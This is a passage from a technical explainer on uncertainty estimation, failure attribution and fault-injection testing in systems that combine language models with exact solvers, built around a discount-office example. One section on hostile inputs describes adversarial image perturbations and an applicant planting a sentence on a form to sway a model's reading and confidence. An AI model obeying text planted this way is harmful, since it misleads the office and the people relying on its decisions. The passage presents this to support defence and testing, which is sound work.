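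The subtracted terms are hard to compute, because they require a sum over every call the model might have written. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy therefore propose a "strong tool" approximation for applications that meet two conditions. The answer must depend strongly on the tool's result, so that the question is hard without the result and almost trivial with it, and the result is easy to infer from the answer. This makes H(z | a, x, y) small. The request must also contain everything needed to write the call, so that the answer adds little information about it. Then H(a | x) and H(a | x, y) nearly cancel, which leaves

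H(y | x) ≈ H(y | z, x) + H(z | a)

The approximation works for the woman's claim if the vision module is the tool. The two possible ages, 67 and 61, have an entropy of 0.88 bits. The decision follows from the age and adds no entropy, so the total of 0.88 bits is correct. If the possible ages are 67 and 69, the decision is certain, but the approximation still gives 0.88 bits because nobody can infer the age from the decision.

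### Tests with unreliable tools

Lymperopoulos and Sarathy tested the approximation with three small open models. For one test, they generated synthetic flower measurements from the Iris dataset, which describes three species by the size of their petals and sepals. GPT-4o turned the measurements into questions, such as which of two collectors will want a particular flower. Each small model had to extract the measurements, call a classifier and answer. A similar test used the Pima diabetes dataset, where the right treatment depends on whether the classifier finds diabetes.

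The classifier was a lookup table with added noise. For half the questions it picked a class at random, and for the rest it gave the correct class a high probability. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy used 30 questions from each dataset to fit the subtracted terms of the full formula and evaluated all methods on the other 120.

The last test used 150 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. The tool was a search program that drew one of the five passages most similar to the question, and the collection contained the right passage for only half of the questions. The table shows each measure's AUROC, which is how well it ranked wrong answers above right ones. All the measures treat answers with the same meaning as the same answer.

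| Test and model | Approximation | Tool's entropy alone | Final answer's entropy alone | Full formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, Llama 3 8B | 0.845 | 0.806 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Iris, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.752 | 0.692 | 0.642 | 0.640 |
| Iris, Mistral 7B | 0.786 | 0.753 | 0.667 | 0.712 |
| Pima, Llama 3 8B | 0.791 | 0.642 | 0.663 | 0.635 |
| Pima, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.675 | 0.664 | 0.515 | 0.656 |
| Pima, Mistral 7B | 0.782 | 0.781 | 0.516 | 0.671 |
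| BoolQ, Llama 3 8B | 0.648 | 0.629 | 0.570 | Not computed |
| BoolQ, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.675 | 0.635 | 0.662 | Not computed |
| BoolQ, Mistral 7B | 0.668 | 0.667 | 0.502 | Not computed |

The approximation did best in every row, but its lead over the tool's entropy alone ranged from 0.001 to 0.149, and with so few questions the smaller leads could be due to chance. For Mistral on BoolQ, the entropy of the answer's exact wording scored 0.711, better than any measure in the table. The full formula did worse than the approximation, probably because 30 questions were too few to fit its subtracted terms.

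The Iris and Pima tests also favoured any measure that includes the tool's entropy, because that entropy was known exactly and was high whenever the classifier guessed. A real vision module can be confident but wrong, in which case the sum would be too low.

### When the tool is an exact solver

An exact solver always returns the same verdict for the same input, so H(z | a) is zero. H(z | a, x, y) is zero for the same reason, and the full formula becomes

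H(y | x) = H(y | z, x) + H(a | x) − H(a | x, y)

The difference between the last two terms is the mutual information I(a; y | x), which measures how much the choice of call affects the answer. The strong-tool approximation omits this quantity. If the call is a formula that the language model translated from a rule, the mutual information measures how much uncertainty about the translation affects the decision.

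Take the split of three narrow and two broad translations from the earlier example, and suppose that the language model reports the solver's verdict faithfully. With equivalent formulas counted as the same call, the entropies in bits for two students are:

| Quantity | Student with 30,000 euros | Student with 12,000 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about the formula, H(a \| x) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Doubt about the formula once the decision is known, H(a \| x, y) | 0 | 0.97 |
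| Solver's entropy, H(z \| a) | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of the report, H(y \| z, x) | 0 | 0 |
| Full entropy of the decision | 0.97 | 0 |
| Strong-tool approximation | 0 | 0 |

For the student with 30,000 euros, the two formulas lead to different decisions, so the decision is as uncertain as the choice of formula. The approximation wrongly gives zero uncertainty. For the student with 12,000 euros, both formulas lead to a grant, so zero is correct.

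This use of the approximation is outside the paper's stated conditions. An ambiguous rule doesn't contain everything needed to write the formula, whereas the tools in the experiments were easy to call. Lymperopoulos and Sarathy acknowledge that the approximation leaves out the entropy of the call, and they expect the approximation to get worse when a system has several tools or calls them repeatedly. The example therefore shows the risk of adding up the uncertainties of the solver and the final answer without checking how the formula was produced.

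An engineer can avoid the problem by running the whole system several times, from the written rule to the decision. Three grants and two refusals give an entropy of 0.97 bits directly. To find where the uncertainty arose, the engineer can then keep one formula fixed and repeat the later steps. If the decisions no longer vary, the translation was the source. Neither test detects the error if the model produces the same wrong translation every time.

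### Errors with a common cause

Many systems multiply their components' confidences, which is correct only if the components' errors are independent. Suppose a second model rereads the age box on every form as a check, and one scan in ten is blurred. Each model misreads the box on 60% of blurred scans and 2% of clear ones, independently within each group, and when both misread it they give the same wrong age.

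Each model is wrong in 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 7.8% of cases. Multiplying 7.8% by 7.8% suggests that both are wrong in 0.6% of cases. The true figure is

0.1 × 0.6² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 3.6%

so the check misses six times as many errors as the multiplication predicts. The same multiplication puts the chance that both models are right at 85%, when it is really 88%. The assumption of independence therefore does the most damage when one component is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

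The office can correct the calculation by estimating error rates separately for blurred and clear scans. Common causes are harder to isolate when two language models misread the same sentence. Xia and colleagues list this area among the open problems. Nobody has established general conditions under which scores from different kinds of components stay calibrated when a system combines them, and results for ensembles of similar models don't carry over directly to these mixed systems.

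### Correcting one output at a time

When someone discovers a wrong decision, the office can look for the cause by replacing one component's output with a correct one, rerunning the remaining steps and checking whether the decision changes. The table shows this test for three people who should not have got the discount. In each case the system used the narrow formula, although the office means the broad one.

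| Claim | Correct only the readings | Correct only the formula | Correct both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-student aged 61, read as 67, income 12,000 | Refused | Granted | Refused |
| Student, income 30,000, read correctly | Granted | Refused | Refused |
| Student, income 17,000, read as 11,000 | Granted | Granted | Refused |

The test attributes the error in the woman's grant to the vision module, and the error in the grant to the student with 30,000 euros to the translation. For the student with 17,000 euros, it seems to identify neither component as the cause, because correcting only one is not enough. *DCFA* (2026) proposes attributing a failure to the step whose correction reduces it most, but here neither correction alone reduces it.

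*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) changes one step of a run, lets the same system continue and measures how the outcomes shift. It assigns blame using Shapley values, which average each step's contribution over every possible order of corrections. In this claim, whichever correction comes second repairs the decision, so the two components each get half the blame. The method's validation so far consists of tests on synthetic cases with known causes.

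The fault can also lie in a document that a component reads. *TRACE* (2026) introduces errors into such documents. In one case, the model's instruction file for paying vendors gives a limit of $50,000, but the official policy sets it at $25,000. The model therefore sends a $45,000 invoice to the ordinary payments department instead of procurement. It then ignores two database fields showing that the invoice needs procurement's approval and doesn't have it yet. Correcting only these later steps, which look like the mistake, would leave the wrong limit in the file. An engineer who replaces outputs one at a time to find a fault should therefore also check the source documents.

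Combining uncertainty across components and tracing failures back both require a record of what each component received and produced. In *Solver Agent*, Morgensztern, Fierro Cota and Mininno (2026) describe such a record for a system that combines language models with exact computation in theoretical physics. It stores every assumption, program, output, correction and verdict from the checking models, so a researcher can revise an assumption or rerun a single computation. They stress that the record doesn't guarantee that the result is correct, since a program can run on the wrong input and a tidy record can document a flawed argument.

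A monitor can also show when a run began to go wrong. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) describes one that compares the evidence a system predicts at each step with the evidence it receives. The monitor squares the difference, scales it by its normal variation and averages the result over three steps. If the average exceeds the 95th percentile of normal runs, the monitor tries a remedy, such as returning to an earlier state or switching tools. A stable run can still end in a wrong answer, as Or points out. In the discount office, the wrong grouping would not trigger the monitor, because the solver returns exactly what the narrow formula implies.

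### Asking a model to read the log

Reading long logs takes people many hours, so researchers have tested whether language models can do the work instead. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. In each system, several language models, called agents, take turns acting and using tools such as a web browser. The task is to name the agent responsible for the failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction, with the later steps adjusted accordingly, would turn the failure into a success.

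Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. As *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, the labels rest on expert judgement and not on replayed runs. Zhang and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the logs in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the error. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when GPT-4o also had the right solution to the original task:

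| Method | Agent, generated systems | Step, generated systems | Agent, hand-built system | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 54.3 | 12.5 | 55.2 | 5.3 |
| One step at a time | 35.2 | 25.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 |
| Repeated halving | 44.1 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 6.9 |

On average, reading the whole log identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases, and reading one step at a time identified the step in 14.2%. The abstract credits both figures to the best method, but no single method achieved both. An agent usually acts several times in a run, so a model can name the right agent but the wrong step. In the generated systems, whose logs have at most ten steps, reading the whole log found the step less often than random choice did. In the longest logs of the hand-built system, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost always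 failed.

Combining two of the methods helped a little. When GPT-4o first named an agent from the whole log and then checked only that agent's steps, it found the decisive step in 12.3% of the hand-built system's failures, compared with 7.9% when it checked every step. The combination used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once.

The answers were more useful in aggregate. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure in the hand-built system. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes another method, FAMAS, which compares many runs from the start and ranks agents by how they occur in failed and successful ones. Every discount claim passes through the same components, so the office would have to compare kinds of claims instead of which components were involved.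 If wrongly granted discounts were concentrated among students without a low income, that would suggest an error in the formula.

More recent results are better but still modest. *DeFA* (2026) reports that judging Who&When logs one step at a time identified the responsible agent in 41% to 47% of cases and the exact step in 22% to 27%, depending on the setting. In about 60% of cases, the chosen step was within three steps of the right one.

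A larger successor, Who&When Pro, doesn't rely on experts to find the cause afterwards. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset's creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. However, the inserted errors can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that one text-game agent's runs contained no written reasoning after the inserted error. Choosing the last step with any reasoning located the error 99.7% of the time, so a high score on those runs doesn't show that a model understood the failure.

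Other researchers question whether each failure has a single correct location. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) allows several steps per run to count as causes. *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions a method that returns a calibrated region of the log instead of one step. A clerk may find a short region that usually contains the error more useful than a single step that is usually wrong.

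### Replaying the run

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests a diagnosis by checking whether it repairs the run. Its benchmark resembles the discount office more than the other benchmarks do. Language models handle refunds, recalls and damage reports for a simulated retailer, using tools that always return the same result for the same input. The hardest tasks include photographed forms with handwritten corrections. An exact program checks the outcome, down to the cent for refunds.

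A diagnosing model reads the log of a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The benchmark restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent finish the task, five times in all. The score, called causal repair, is

share of successes with the replacement − share of successes with the agent's original action

Subtracting the success rate with the original action is necessary because an agent may succeed on a second try without any help. If four of five runs succeed with the replacement action and one of five with the original, the causal repair is 60 percentage points.

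Canale and Soulis tested 13 diagnosing models on 62 failures that had recurred when the agents were restarted, averaging 66 steps each. The best model, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points on causal repair. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

Older benchmarks can reward a method for always naming the last step as the source of a failure. Canale and Soulis cite an analysis in which that answer was correct for 67% to 96% of the failures in existing collections. In their replay tests, forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its causal repair by 17.1 points.

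Models that diagnosed failures well weren't always good at preventing them. In a second test, five models watched runs in progress without knowing whether a run would fail, and could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing finished runs but the worst at this task, where it scored 14.5 points lower on the same runs.

A discount claim is much easier to replay than a 66-step run, because the office can store the readings and the formula, and the solver will process them the same way each time. But in causal repair, any replacement that corrects the outcome counts as a success, even if it leaves the original cause in place. Changing the last step from "grant" to "refuse" would repair the claim from the student with 30,000 euros, but the next student with a high income would still get the discount. The office should therefore replay a proposed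 correction on other claims too.

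## Testing whether the warnings can be trusted

Replaying a failed run tests a diagnosis after the failure. An office that relies on warnings also needs to know beforehand how often they name the right component and how often they appear when nothing is wrong. The most direct way to find out is fault injection, in which an engineer puts a known fault into one component, runs the system and checks which component it flags. The engineer also runs the system without a planted fault to check for false warnings, because a system that flagged every component would find every planted fault.

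### Designing the test

The discount office could start from past claims that clerks decided correctly and plant one fault at a time:

| Planted fault | Correct warning |
|---|---|
| A blurred age box on the scan | The age reading |
| The narrow formula instead of the broad one | The formula |
| "At most 15,000" instead of "below 15,000" in the solver's input | The program that prepares the input |
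| None | No warning |

The test then measures the share of planted faults that the system locates correctly, the share for which it names the wrong component, and the share of fault-free claims that trigger any warning.

The way the engineer plants a fault affects what the test measures. If the engineer changes the age from 61 to 67 after the vision module has read the form, the 67 keeps the confidence that the module assigned to 61. This tests whether later checks detect a wrong age, but not whether the module would assign low confidence to its own misreading. To test that, the engineer has to blur the scan and let the module make the mistake.

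A planted fault may also have no effect on the outcome. The narrow formula changes decisions only for students whose income is not low, so the system would still decide most test claims correctly. The engineer has to decide in advance how to score warnings about the formula on those claims. They should count as correct, because the formula is wrong whichever claim the system is processing.

### A large test on document search

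*From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers questions from passages that a search program finds. Like the discount office, these systems pass work along a chain of components, though none of the components is a logic solver. One component may rewrite the question, an embedder turns it into numbers for the search, a retriever finds passages, a reranker may reorder them, and a language model writes the answer.

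Their tool, RAGLog, reads the logs of all these steps. It applies fixed rules, measures text similarity and queries a small language model. A classifier trained on labelled runs then uses the combined results to assess each stage. RAGLog doesn't need the correct answer to the user's question.

The researchers planted faults with a program placed between the system and the outside services it uses. The program altered the input or output of one stage during the run, so the later stages reacted as they would to a real fault. For example, it added a wrong year to a rewritten question, cut a question in half before the embedder received it, or removed the passages that contained the answer. Two language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, then judged every stage against the correct answer and the supporting evidence, without being told where the fault was planted. A third model settled disagreements.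 This procedure confirmed a fault at the intended stage in only 345 of 634 runs, because often the altered stage still worked properly or later stages made up for the change.

The final test used 480 of these runs, with a confirmed fault at the intended stage in 322, and 1,500 natural runs in which nobody had planted anything. Naveed and colleagues compared RAGLog with two general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, which received the same logs:

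| System | Planted faults located | Natural faults located | False alarms on fault-free natural runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLog | 90% | 78% | 13.6% |
| Claude Code | 80% | 46% | 5.4% |
| Codex | 87% | 40% | 4.0% |

A system that does well on planted faults can miss most natural ones. The two agents located at least 80% of the planted faults but fewer than half of the natural ones, perhaps because planted faults such as a wrong year or half a question are easy to spot in a log. Similarly, RAGLog found 91% of the faulty embedder stages in the runs with planted faults, but none of the ten that occurred naturally.

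The false-alarm rate matters more when faults are rare. Of the natural runs, 37% contained a fault, and 78% of the runs that RAGLog flagged were faulty. If only 2% of an office's runs were faulty, and RAGLog's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, 1,000 runs would produce about 17 correct warnings and 133 false alarms, so only about one flagged run in nine would contain a fault.

These figures also depend on the judges, two models that disagreed on 24% of the natural runs and 38% of those with planted faults. RAGLog's default version uses Claude Haiku 5.5, which comes from the same company as one of the judges and the model that settled disagreements, so these models could share some errors. Versions of RAGLog built on models from OpenAI and Google also beat both agents on natural faults, though by smaller margins.

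### Why wrong answers are a poor yardstick

Much research tests warnings by checking whether they predict wrong final answers, which takes far less work than planting faults. This method can misjudge a good localiser because a system can answer correctly even when one stage fails, as happened in 202 of the 551 natural runs with a faulty stage. Naveed and colleagues describe an employee who asks what "GDPR" stands for. The search misses the section that defines it, but the language model answers correctly from its training. A warning about the search would be right, and it would be useful for the next question about the company's procedures. A test based on final answers would still count it as a false alarm.

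A score that rises on every difficult question may have a high AUROC for predicting wrong answers but never identify the component that failed. An example in which the system finds the right fault is even weaker evidence, because researchers can choose the example after seeing the results.

The evidence needed also depends on how the office uses the warning. A good AUROC may be enough if the score only ranks suspect cases for a clerk, but automatic payment needs a threshold that stays reliable, as Xia and colleagues note.

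### Hybrid systems and planted faults

Few studies plant faults in systems that combine learned modules with exact reasoning, and even fewer plant them in a component. *NeSySpec* (2026) does something similar with a system that audits the technical specifications of aircraft, using logic tensor networks to test records against engineering rules. A program corrupted some records, and the system detected the incoherent ones with an AUROC of 0.979. When it compared records with satellite images, the AUROC was 0.994, against 0.748 for a vision-language model that received only instructions. The system also names the rule that a record contradicts. But the corruptions are in the data that the system audits, so the test doesn't show whether the system would notice a fault in one of its own parts. The program that corrupted the records also supplied the labels, and real mistakes may look different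 from its corruptions.

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks a language model's reasoning by translating each step into Prolog, a logic programming language. If a step fails, the fault may be in the reasoning or in the translation. To tell which, the system translates the step twice, once directly and once from a stricter restatement. If the two translations differ greatly, or if the failure disappears after a small rewording that the text allows, the system attributes the failure to the translation.

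On 240 hand-checked reasoning traces, SymDiag separated sound traces from defective ones with an F1 score of 70.7%, higher than the alternatives tested. Removing the part that distinguishes translation errors from reasoning errors lowered the score substantially. This is indirect evidence that the distinction helps, but Cui and colleagues don't compare the assigned causes with known ones. They could do so by corrupting only the Prolog code of a sound step, then only its reasoning, and checking whether the assigned cause changes to match. They report that translation errors fell from 20.1% to almost zero after three rounds of feedback, but these were syntax errors, which Prolog detects anyway.

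Another approach changes the input in ways that shouldn't matter. Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026), in *SETA*, apply it to a railway inspection system made of several neural networks. They state for each network what should stay the same, for instance that light fog must not change which objects a detector finds. They then run the original and altered images and record which networks break their rule. A network's failure contribution is

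FC = (failed runs in which this network breaks its rule) / (all failed runs)

where a run fails if any network breaks its rule. No one has to label the images.

Suppose the discount office darkens its scans slightly and 50 claims fail this test. The age reading changes in 45 of them and the decision in 20, so the vision module's contribution is 0.9 and the solver's is 0.4, even though the solver correctly processed every age it received. The score measures association, and a component can score high just because it passes on another component's mistake. The method also misses errors that stay the same. If the module reads 61 as 67 on both the original and the darkened scan, the reading doesn't change and no rule is broken.

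### Abstaining with a guarantee

A method called split conformal prediction turns a confidence score into a rule with a mathematical guarantee. Instead of a single answer, it returns a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. For the age field, it would work like this:

1. A clerk records the correct age on 99 forms that the vision module did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
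2. For each form, the system computes a score, 1 minus the probability that the module gave to the correct age. A high score means that the module found the truth surprising.
3. The office chooses an error target α, here 10%. With n calibration cases, the threshold is the score with rank

 ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

 counting from the smallest, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
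4. For a new form, the system keeps every age whose score is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.75. The system then keeps every age with a probability of at least 0.25. On the woman's form, 67 has probability 0.7 and 61 has 0.3, so both remain and the system passes the form to a clerk. If one age on another form has probability 0.98, only that age remains and the system continues.

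The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new form resembles the old ones, so that any of the 100 forms could equally well have come last, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set contains the correct age with a probability of at least 90%. This holds even for a poor module, which produces larger sets.

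The 90% is an average over both possible calibration sets and forms. With 99 calibration cases, the true rate for one particular calibration set typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. The rate can also differ between kinds of form. If one scan in ten is blurred, the prediction sets could contain the right age for 95% of the clear scans and only 45% of the blurred ones, and still average 90%. One response is to calibrate on similar cases, as *ConformaDecompose* does.

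The guarantee also doesn't limit the error rate among the forms the system handles alone. Suppose the system gives one age for 60 of 100 forms and several possible ages for the other 40, and ten of these 100 sets miss the correct age. All ten misses could be among the 60 forms with a single age, in which case about 17% of the automatic readings would be wrong.

The guarantee also doesn't identify which component is faulty. If the office calibrates only the final decision, a set containing both "grant" and "refuse" doesn't show whether the age or the formula is in doubt. Separate sets for student status, age and income show which field is uncertain, but not whether the formula is wrong. And if each set misses the true value 10% of the time, at least one of the three could be wrong on up to 30% of forms.

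KnowNo, a robot planner from 2023, uses the method to decide when to ask for help. A language model proposes several next actions and assigns each a probability, and the conformal threshold removes the unlikely ones. The robot carries out the action if only one remains, and asks a person if several do. For example, if a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the table and the robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave, it should ask which one. The discount system could treat the two readings of the rule in the same way, provided that the office had enough past rules with known intended meanings to calibrate the threshold.

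### How much a clean record proves

An office can limit errors among accepted claims more directly by checking a sample of them. Suppose it fixes its threshold, then has clerks check 300 new claims that the system accepted, and they find no errors. If the true error rate is p and the errors are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

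so at 95% confidence, the error rate could still be about 1%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of cases. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 claims without an error. If the clerks found one error in the 300, the upper limit would rise to about 1.6%.

*An LLM-Orchestrated Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Verifying Diagnostic Signal Reachability in Electronic Systems* (2026) applies this reasoning to a hybrid system for circuit boards. A language model identifies what the pins of each device do, and exact programs follow the connections to determine which signals the board monitors. The dangerous mistake is to declare an unmonitored signal monitored, because people then no longer review it. The system did not do this for any of the 52 unmonitored signals in the main test, which gives an upper limit of 5.8% on the rate of this mistake. A smaller test with other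 language models also produced no such mistakes, but it contained only 14 unmonitored signals, so the same calculation for a single run gives an upper limit of about 19%.

The calculation assumes that the office chose its threshold before it saw the 300 claims. If it tried several thresholds on those claims and kept one that gave no errors, that choice would partly explain the absence of errors. The calculation also assumes that future claims will resemble the sample, so a sample of pensioners alone would not be enough if other people also file claims.

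### Comparing methods that need only text

Many offices use commercial models that return only text, so the reliability of black-box methods matters to them. Wang and Zhang tested 24 such methods with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on three open-ended question sets and one multiple-choice set. For each combination, they set aside 50 questions for tuning and used 500 for evaluation. Methods that sample a model repeatedly generally got five samples. GPT-5.1 judged the open-ended answers.

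The methods that did well mostly had the model compare several possible answers. In VPD, the model lists candidate answers, including "none of the above", and gives them probabilities that add up to 1. DiNCo lowers the confidence in an answer if the model is also highly confident in competing answers. SteerConf asks the same question with instructions to be more or less cautious, then measures how stable the answers and confidence are. T3 has the model write an explanation for every option of a multiple-choice question before judging them together. UF separates the model's uncertainty about the question from how firmly it sticks to a particular option.

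| Method | AUROC, open | ECE, open | AUROC, multiple choice | ECE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, asked once | 0.722 | 0.23 | 0.758 | 0.17 |
| Stated confidence, five samples | 0.808 | 0.12 | 0.809 | 0.11 |
| VPD, asked once | 0.771 | 0.14 | 0.795 | 0.09 |
| VPD, five samples | 0.825 | 0.09 | 0.844 | 0.06 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.761 | 0.16 | 0.692 | 0.17 |
| DiNCo | 0.817 | 0.13 | Not tested | Not tested |
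| SteerConf | 0.826 | 0.16 | 0.765 | 0.10 |
| T3 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.858 | 0.13 |
| UF | Not tested | Not tested | 0.856 | 0.12 |

SteerConf ranked errors best on open questions, but its lead over VPD with five samples was only 0.001. On multiple-choice questions, it came tenth of the 16 variants tested. The best method on open questions also depended on the model. SteerConf had the highest AUROC for the two Qwen models, and VPD with five samples had the highest for DeepSeek. For GPT-5-mini, a simpler method that lists two candidate answers had the highest.

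Calibration was even less stable. For conversational questions, SteerConf had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 with Qwen3-30B and 0.44 with GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini answered 96% of those questions correctly, but the instruction to be cautious made its confidence far too low. Simply asking GPT-5-mini once for its confidence gave an ECE of 0.01.

VPD with five samples is a reasonable starting point, since it did well in both settings and needs no access to the model's internals. But an office would have to test it with its own model and documents. All four datasets consist of questions and answers, but Wang and Zhang point out that in systems that use tools, uncertainty can also come from the plan, the tool's result or an earlier step, and that methods designed for single answers may be unsuitable.

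### Changed data and hostile inputs

Confidence often fails to adjust when questions become harder. When asked once for its confidence, Qwen3-30B gave these results in the same comparison:

| Questions | Correct answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CoQA, conversations about a text | 88% | 0.08 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 72% | 0.25 |
| HotpotQA, combining several facts | 35% | 0.58 |

If the model was overconfident throughout, as it generally was on the harder questions, these values imply an average confidence of 93% to 97% on all three sets. Accuracy fell by 53 percentage points while confidence hardly changed. If an office chose its confidence threshold using the easy questions, that threshold would therefore let through most of the errors on the hard ones.

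Training for calibration reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. RLCR, for example, was less well calibrated on unfamiliar questions. Fault detectors also lose accuracy in new settings. When Naveed and colleagues trained RAGLog on four systems and tested it on a fifth, its F1 score for natural faults fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

For the discount office, the change might be a new form layout, a different scanner or a rise in applications from students. A monitor can detect some of these changes without access to the correct decisions, for instance by tracking the share of student claims or the average brightness of the scans. It can then send more claims to clerks until the office recalibrates the system. The monitor would miss a change that does not affect those figures, such as a new legal definition of income.

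People can also design an input to produce a confident mistake. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person. An image classifier had labelled the original "panda" with a probability of 58%, but it labelled the altered version "gibbon" with a probability of 99%. Confidence scores don't protect against this attack, because it raises the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer.

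Language models have a related weakness because text in a document can influence how they treat it. SteerConf shows that instructions alone can greatly change the confidence a model states. An applicant who writes a sentence to the model on the form might therefore change both how the model reads the form and how much confidence it states in that reading.

A conformal guarantee doesn't cover attacks, because altered forms don't resemble the calibration cases. A check that the applicant's form can't influence is a more robust defence. If the office compares the age with a population register, an attacker would have to falsify the register entry too. A test of this defence should include altered forms among the planted faults and count how often the system accepts one without a warning.

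### A commercial service: AWS's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks offer this kind of verification to ordinary companies. A company supplies a written policy, and a language model translates it into variables and formal rules that the company's staff can inspect and test. When a chatbot answers a customer, several language models translate the exchange into the policy's variables. If too few translations agree, the service reports that the text is ambiguous. Otherwise, a solver compares the translation with the rules and returns one of the verdicts described earlier, such as VALID or IMPOSSIBLE.

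In *AWS's Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*, Nihill quotes Byron Cook, who leads the group, as saying that people still decide "what should be true and not true". Nihill illustrates the idea with a short proof: sharks are fish, no fish live on land, so sharks don't live on land. The conclusion is correct and the inference is valid, but the second premise is doubtful, because mudskippers are fish that spend much of their time on land. Given that premise, a solver would also accept the false conclusion that mudskippers don't live on land. Cook also mentions ambiguous questions as a limit of the method.

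When AWS released the service for general use in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". "Up to" means that this is the best case, not the typical result. Accuracy is also a poor measure on its own when most replies are correct. If ten of 1,000 replies are wrong, a checker that approves all of them is 99% accurate but catches none of the errors. A customer would need to know how often the service approves a wrong reply, rejects a correct one, and gives no verdict.

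Later in 2025, AWS researchers published a more specific figure for a two-stage design of this kind. They reported more than 99% "soundness", meaning that the system almost never declares an invalid statement valid. A system can achieve this by declining to approve many valid statements, so readers also need to know what share of valid statements it approves.

Both figures come from the company. Nihill's interview describes how the technology works and what it might be used for, but reports no accuracy test. An outside evaluation would need published policies, replies with known errors, and deliberately mistranslated rules. The mistranslated rules matter most to the discount office, because even a perfect score on translating replies wouldn't reveal that the service had adopted the narrow formula.

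### When the fault corrupts the warning too

All these tests face the objection that a faulty component may also produce its own warning, in which case the warning is least reliable when the component is wrong. A vision module that has learned to read a certain 1 as a 7 computes its confidence from the same faulty features, so it will give the 7 high confidence. Language models that review their own formulas have the same problem.

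Experiments with formal specifications support this objection, showing that a poor warning can do more harm than none if the system acts on it automatically. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two ways of finding errors in formalisations before repairing them. When a language model reviewed the formalisations, its false alarms led to changes that spoiled correct ones, and more were spoiled than fixed. Diagnosis by a program with fixed rules spoiled only 1.3% of the correct formalisations, nearly ten times fewer than the language model's review.

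A check can also inherit an error from the material it examines. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) studied specifications that language models wrote for programs, including faulty ones. A good specification should make a faulty program fail verification. In the less common but dangerous cases where the faulty program passed, the specification had more often copied the program's mistake than been too weak to expose it. Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a specification that was both valid in form and consistent with the requirement. Giving the model only the requirement, and not the program, would prevent it from copying the program's mistakes.

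The usual solution is to add checks that don't depend on the suspect component. An exact program can't misinterpret text the way a language model can, but it may be unable to detect the model's misinterpretation. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) translates requirements into temporal logic, which describes how a system may behave over time, and filters the results with a symbolic program. The filter caught 28.4% of the faulty translations: 8.7% didn't parse, 12.3% were self-contradictory, and 7.4% were trivial. The other 71.6%, which were well-formed formulas with the wrong meaning, all passed.

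A second language model can examine meaning, though it may share the first one's errors. Wang and Zhang cite research in which comparing a model's answer with another model's added useful information, even when the second model was weaker. But the models should answer separately. Wang and Zhang tested a method in which several agents discussed their answers before reporting confidence, and they suspect that the majority sometimes led the minority into the same mistake. SymDiag's two translations take different forms, but one language model writes both, so both can contain the same misreading of the original step.

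If the office has enough cases with known answers, it can measure whether two readers err independently. It compares the second reader's overall error rate with its error rate on the cases the first reader got wrong. If the readers are independent, the two rates are the same. In the earlier example of two models reading the age box, the second erred in 47% of the cases where the first did (3.6% divided by 7.8%), six times its usual rate. The second reader therefore catches only about half of the first one's mistakes.

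This estimate requires many labelled forms because it uses only the first reader's errors. A thousand forms would contain about 78 errors, enough to estimate the 47% to within about 11 percentage points. The office can get more errors by planting faults, and it can choose faults that may affect both readers, such as a blurred scan for two vision modules or an ambiguous sentence for two language models. It should also compare the rates separately for each cause, because two readers can fail independently on smudged digits and still fail together on every form with a new layout.
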